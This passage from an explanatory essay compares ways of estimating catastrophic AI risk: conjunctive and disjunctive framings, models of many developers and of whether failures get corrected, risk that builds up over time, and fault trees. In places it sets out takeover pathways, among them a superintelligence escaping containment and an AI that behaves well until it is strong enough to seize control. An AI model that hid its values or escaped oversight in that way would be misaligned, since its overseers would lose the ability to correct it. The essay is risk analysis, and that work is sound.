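This matters for routes that people can't name. Carlsmith's small allowance for catastrophes outside his premises resembles the mechanics' "all other problems" category. Soares has the same difficulty with rescues, since he says in the 2021 comments that most of his hope comes from some surprise he hasn't thought of yet. If forecasters underestimate unlisted possibilities as the mechanics did, Carlsmith may have allowed too little for unlisted disasters, and Soares may have done the same for unlisted rescues.

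Asking for numbers of cases instead of probabilities may help a little. Tversky and Koehler found that separate estimates exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies. The mechanics were already thinking about 100 cars, however, so this isn't a complete remedy. When people compared only two possibilities, their probabilities added up to about 100%, so it is worth asking forecasters directly how likely humanity is to survive and comparing the answer with the total from their list.

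### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive, any one of which would be enough. Their paper describes four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building an extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to one.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful systems, but the systems' goals keep them from destroying us.
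- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

In this picture, survival is disjunctive because catastrophe happens only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare the safeguards to layers of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one layer is harmless unless it lines up with holes in all the others.

An estimate avoids counting survival twice if it uses each safeguard's chance of working when the earlier ones have failed. Similarly, if you were stranded on an island and two companies might each send a boat, the second company would add to your chance of rescue only in cases where the first sent nothing, because you need only one boat.

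The table shows the estimates that they work out for several imaginary readers.

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

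The strong optimist gives each safeguard nine times the chance of working that the pessimist does. Multiplying the safeguards' chances of failure turns these moderate disagreements into a huge one, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe ends up 6,561 times the optimist's.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even if there is an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban saves us, alignment or oversight must succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%. They think the difficulties facing each safeguard make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable.

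Their estimates cover a few thousand years, so we can't compare them directly with Carlsmith's figure for 2070. A long period makes oversight much harder, because small risks accumulate and old safety methods may fail with each more powerful generation of AI. It also makes a lasting technical barrier less likely, since researchers may eventually solve a problem that stops them for decades.

Their method is still open to Soares's criticism of Carlsmith. The moderate optimist gets 6% by giving each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working, but may not be imagining a world in which the earlier safeguards have failed. If a ban has failed because countries are racing, for example, developers may also have less time for alignment. The risk would more than double, from 6% to 13%, if the four chances were 50%, 45%, 35% and 25% instead.

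Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges facing the four stories are structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. A conflict over resources could give AI systems goals opposed to ours, and would also make them harder to control.

On the other hand, success with one safeguard can weaken another. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety measure stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues want people to make better use of accidents and near misses to argue for a ban, but they do not conclude that we should let accidents happen, since any one accident would cause harm and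 may do little to bring about a ban.

### Two descriptions of one world

In Soares's account, humanity has to succeed at everything to survive, while *AI Survival Stories* describes several ways to survive, any one of which is enough. Both accounts can be true, because each way to survive has its own requirements.

In a simple model, humanity can survive in two ways. A ban works if governments agree to it (40%) and can enforce it (50%), so it has a 20% chance of working. Alignment works if researchers find a safe method (50%) and every developer uses it (60%), so it has a 30% chance. If these four events are independent, the chance of survival is 1 − 0.80 × 0.70, or 44%.

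We can describe exactly the same world as a list of four things that must all go right.

| Requirement | Chance taken alone | Chance given the requirements above |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to a ban, or researchers find a safe method | 70% | 70% |
| Governments agree to a ban, or every developer uses a safe method | 76% | 83% |
| Governments can enforce a ban, or researchers find a safe method | 75% | 83% |
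| Governments can enforce a ban, or every developer uses a safe method | 80% | 92% |
| Product | 32% | 44% |

The conditional chances give 44%, the same answer as before. Multiplying the chances taken alone gives only 32%, because each of the four underlying events appears in two rows and the product counts its failure twice. So two people who have the same beliefs about the world and calculate correctly should reach the same estimate, even if one describes survival as conjunctive and the other describes it as disjunctive.

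We can therefore check an estimate by working out the chances of catastrophe and survival separately and seeing whether they add up to 100%. Someone who accepts both Carlsmith's original figures and Soares's three conditions gets a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival. These add up to only 27.5%, so at least one set of figures has to change. The check works only if both estimates cover the same period and the same kind of catastrophe, and if each is thought through separately. Using Carlsmith's reworded premises couldn't have revealed a mistake, because each of their figures was 100% minus the original.

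Reckless developers matter most when they threaten several ways to survive at once. In the simple world, suppose they reduce the chance that every developer uses a safe method from 60% to 10%. The chance of survival falls from 44% to 24%, most of it from a ban. But the same developers may also evade a ban. If they reduce the chance of enforcing it from 50% to 10%, the chance of survival falls further, to 9%. There are still two ways to survive, but both depend on controlling the least careful developers. Survival through a technical plateau, or through defences strong enough to contain a reckless developer's system, would not depend on this.

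## What happens to the estimate when these factors are combined?

The difficulty of alignment, the number of developers and the chance of correction all affect the total risk. We can combine them in a small model with illustrative inputs. As before, a developer fails if it deploys a dangerous misaligned system by a fixed date. In this model, any failure that people don't correct is a catastrophe.

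| | Hard world | Easy world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that we live in it | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that each developer fails | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that a failure goes uncorrected | 20% | 5% |

For a single developer, we multiply down each column and add the results:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0300 + 0.0007, or about 3%

### Ten developers

Now suppose there are ten developers, who fail independently within each world. The total also depends on whether their failures are corrected independently.

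Correction might succeed or fail afresh each time, perhaps because it depends on whether one company's staff notice a problem early enough. Each developer then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the hard world (0.50 × 0.20) and a 0.1% chance in the easy world. The chance that at least one does is:

0.30 × (1 − 0.90^10) + 0.70 × (1 − 0.999^10) = 0.195 + 0.007, or about 20%

Alternatively, the world's defences might hold either against every failure or against none, perhaps because they depend on whether governments can shut down any data centre in time. A catastrophe then requires at least one failure and defences that don't hold:

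0.30 × (1 − 0.50^10) × 0.20 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.98^10) × 0.05 = 0.060 + 0.006, or about 7%

Most of the difference comes from the hard world, where ten developers produce five failures on average. If each correction has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 33%, compared with 80% if they succeed or fail together.

Suppose instead that 90% of failures go uncorrected in both worlds. The calculations become:

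- One developer: 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.135 + 0.013, or about 15%
- Ten, corrected afresh each time: 0.30 × (1 − 0.55^10) + 0.70 × (1 − 0.982^10) = 0.299 + 0.116, or about 42%
- Ten, with shared defences: 0.30 × (1 − 0.50^10) × 0.90 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.98^10) × 0.90 = 0.270 + 0.115, or about 38%

The same formulas give the figures for a hundred developers.

| Developers | Correction usually works, afresh each time | Correction usually works, shared defences | Correction rarely works, afresh each time | Correction rarely works, shared defences |
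|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 20% | 7% | 42% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 9% | 89% | 82% |

The correlation between attempts to correct misaligned systems therefore matters greatly when those attempts usually succeed. With ten developers, it changes the total by a factor of three if people stop most powerful misaligned systems, but it makes little difference if, as Yudkowsky believes, people will almost never stop one.

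In the model, the hard world is the relevant one for Carlsmith's premise 5. Given at least one failure there, going from one developer to ten raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 65% if each failure has an independent chance of being corrected, but leaves it at 20% if shared defences stop either all failures or none. A critic who wants to raise the probability of premise 5 because there are many developers must therefore argue that stopping one failure is little evidence that people could stop the next.

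The difficulty of alignment is still just as important. If we double the chance of a hard world to 60% and go back to the original correction rates, the totals for ten developers rise from 20% to 39% and from 7% to 12%.

### Risk that builds up over time

The fixed date hides another important input. Suppose that as long as no catastrophe has happened, there is a constant yearly hazard, h, of one. If we divide T years into many short intervals and multiply the chances of surviving each, the product approaches exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. So:

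P(catastrophe within T years) = 1 − exp(−hT)

| Years until a secured state | Hazard of 2% a year | Hazard of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 25 | 39% | 12% |
| 50 | 63% | 22% |

The total risk stops growing when the world reaches a secured state. If it never does and the annual hazard h never falls, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, however small h is. The total risk depends only on the product of h and the wait T, so 40 years at 0.5% are as dangerous as 10 years at 2%. A slowdown in AI development helps only if it lowers the hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the wait.

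Nobody knows when a secured state will arrive. If catastrophe has a constant yearly chance h and a secured state has a constant yearly chance s, the probability that catastrophe comes first is h / (h + s). When h is 2% and s is 5%, that probability is 2/7, or about 29%. Raising s to 10% lowers it to about 17%.

If each developer independently adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual hazard, ten developers produce an annual hazard of 2%. If the field starts from nothing and grows by one developer a year, the cumulative risk is about 10% after 10 years and 33% after 20. Doubling the time quadruples the accumulated hazard because the average number of developers doubles too.

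Even a strict limit for each developer can therefore allow a large total. Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that one developer's systems cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", after which regulators would reassess them. Ten developers that each used up this allowance in 20 one-year windows would have an 18% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, if the risks were independent. (Their definition of catastrophe starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.)

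The risks in different years can share a common cause, just as the risks from different developers can. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, and the hazard is 10% a year if it is hard and 0.1% if it isn't. Calculating the 20-year risk in each case and then averaging gives the correct figure, 28%. Putting the average hazard of 3.1% into the formula instead gives 46%, which is too high because it ignores that each safe year is some evidence that alignment is easy. After ten safe years, the chance that alignment is hard has fallen from 30% to 13%.

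### After a failure that people survive

If we hold the hazard constant, we also assume that nobody learns anything. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year, the world will reach a secured state after 25 years, and people survive a frightening failure in year 5.

| Response to the failure | Hazard afterwards | Risk over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting controls | 0.5% | 18% |
| Controls that lapse after three years | 0.5%, then 2% again | 37% |
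| None | 2% | 39% |
| Governments race to build their own systems | 3% | 50% |

The temporary controls barely help, because they lower the hazard for only three of the remaining twenty years. The pauses in gain-of-function research lasted about as long. A response might come sooner and last longer if developers had prepared for it. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case current methods start to fail. One such alternative is training systems not to resist shutdown.

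A failure is also evidence that alignment is hard, even when people correct it. In the model with ten developers and the original correction rates, the chance that the first developer to deploy fails and people stop its system is 40% in the hard world (0.50 × 0.80) but only 1.9% in the easy one (0.02 × 0.95). Seeing this happen should raise our estimate of the chance of a hard world from 30% to 90%.

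If each failure has an independent chance of being corrected, the estimated risk from the other nine developers rises from 19% to 55% after the failure. The response would have to halve both their chance of failing and the chance that a failure goes uncorrected to bring the risk back down to about 18%. A response can therefore reduce the risk and still leave the estimate higher than it was before the failure.

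With shared defences, the same event would prove that they hold, leaving no remaining risk. That conclusion is too reassuring, because defences that stop this year's systems may not stop more capable ones. OpenAI's success in catching its own misbehaving agents in 2026 is reassuring about future systems only to the extent that they will be similar to those agents.

### Fault trees

For decades, engineers have studied nuclear power stations and other dangerous systems with fault trees, which combine "and" with "or". A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and branches down into its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

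Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a superintelligence that improves itself and takes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

- A superintelligence of this kind is possible.
- People build the "seed" AI that can improve itself into one.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
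- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

This top layer is as conjunctive as Carlsmith's list, but it has OR gates below it. For example, people could build the seed AI by designing a new kind of system or by copying a human brain into software.

In two places, Barrett and Baum could not decide which gate to use, so they wrote "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI improves itself. Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one measure can keep the AI safe, all four must fail for it to be unsafe, and the probability of that is about 6%. If all four are needed, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, and the probability rises to about 94%. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of an uncertain gate. People who are unsure whether catastrophe or survival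 is the conjunctive outcome could do the same.

The tree does not include the number of developers. The condition that people build a seed AI is met whether one project builds it or fifty do, and a rival team appears only as a possible saboteur. The tree also has no probabilities, although it allows for some common causes. For instance, a board that reviews risky research could affect every way of building the seed AI.

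Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added illustrative numbers in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They set three of the six conditions to 100% for convenience and based the other three on a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
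| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 55% |
| The AI does not develop safe goals itself | 95% | 50% | 91% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | 25% |

The containment figures depend partly on whether people will get a warning. Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them. Baum and colleagues found Goertzel's view much more plausible, but let this disagreement change the figures by only ten percentage points because containment also depends on other factors.

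They warn that 25% is probably too high, since people may never build a seed AI. But averaging each condition separately can make it too low, for the same reason as averaging Carlsmith's reviewers premise by premise. With equal weights for both men, averaging each condition and then multiplying gives 26%, while multiplying each man's probabilities and then averaging the two products gives 31%.

Baum and colleagues discuss one link between the conditions. Cutting an AI off from the world makes containment more likely to succeed, but could make it harder for the AI to learn human values. They leave the launch of several systems to future research, though it could greatly change the estimate. If each launch carried a 25% risk, the total risk from ten launches would be 94% if they were independent, but still 25% if they always succeeded or failed together.

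### Several routes and many actors

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, using software that can take probability estimates. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, which is part of the project, describes two groups of routes to catastrophe. In one, a misaligned AI project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, nobody does, but people lose control to many AI systems, gradually or suddenly, or destroy most of what they value by competing with one another.

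No future can belong to both groups, so we can add their probabilities without double counting. The routes still share causes. For example, fast progress makes misalignment harder to correct and also helps the leading project get further ahead.

The MTAIR model represents competition by the leader's head start and by whether advanced AI is spread across several projects. It does not count developers. In the model, other projects' AI systems can stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. But in scenarios where nobody gains one, the model leaves out the possibility that some systems are aligned and others are not, and the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control.

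Models of cyberattacks do include the number of people involved. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They avoid steps that could fail for the same reason as an earlier step, so as not to count that reason twice.

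Multiplying by the number of attackers works for cyberattacks because each attack adds to the total damage, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once. In the hard world, 10 developers × 50% × 20% gives an average of one uncorrected failure, but only a 65% chance of at least one. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, so anyone applying it to developers would need to calculate that chance instead of the average.

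*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independent inputs and that this assumption is rarely justified. Dropping it takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45.

One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the chances of which others. The small model with ten developers is a simple example, with arrows from the difficulty of alignment to each developer's failure and to correction. Larger networks can be hard to manage, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain a loop, such as a failure that prompts new rules that make later failures less likely. Modellers can represent loops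 by giving each year its own copy of the variables, but then they have many more probabilities to estimate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) describes four pathways: misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations, and competition to deploy. It combines them with an unspecified function instead of assuming independence, because the pathways can overlap and affect one another. It treats competition as a general pressure on developers and doesn't specify how many there are. The paper gives no probabilities, so its framework can't be used to estimate how much a tenth developer would add to the risk.

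It includes recovery, which the MTAIR model leaves out. To calculate existential risk, it multiplies the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the chance that the catastrophe leads to permanent ruin, then adds the chance of permanent ruin without such a catastrophe. The second term covers people gradually losing control of their future, which a list of stages that begins with a disaster would miss.

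They also point out that a good policy can make recovery look less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and people would recover half the time, so the risk of permanent ruin from this route is 10%. A new safety rule then prevents most of the milder catastrophes, leaving a 2% chance of one from which people would recover and a 9% chance of one from which they wouldn't. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe has fallen from 50% to 18%, even though the risk of permanent ruin has fallen from 10% to 9%.
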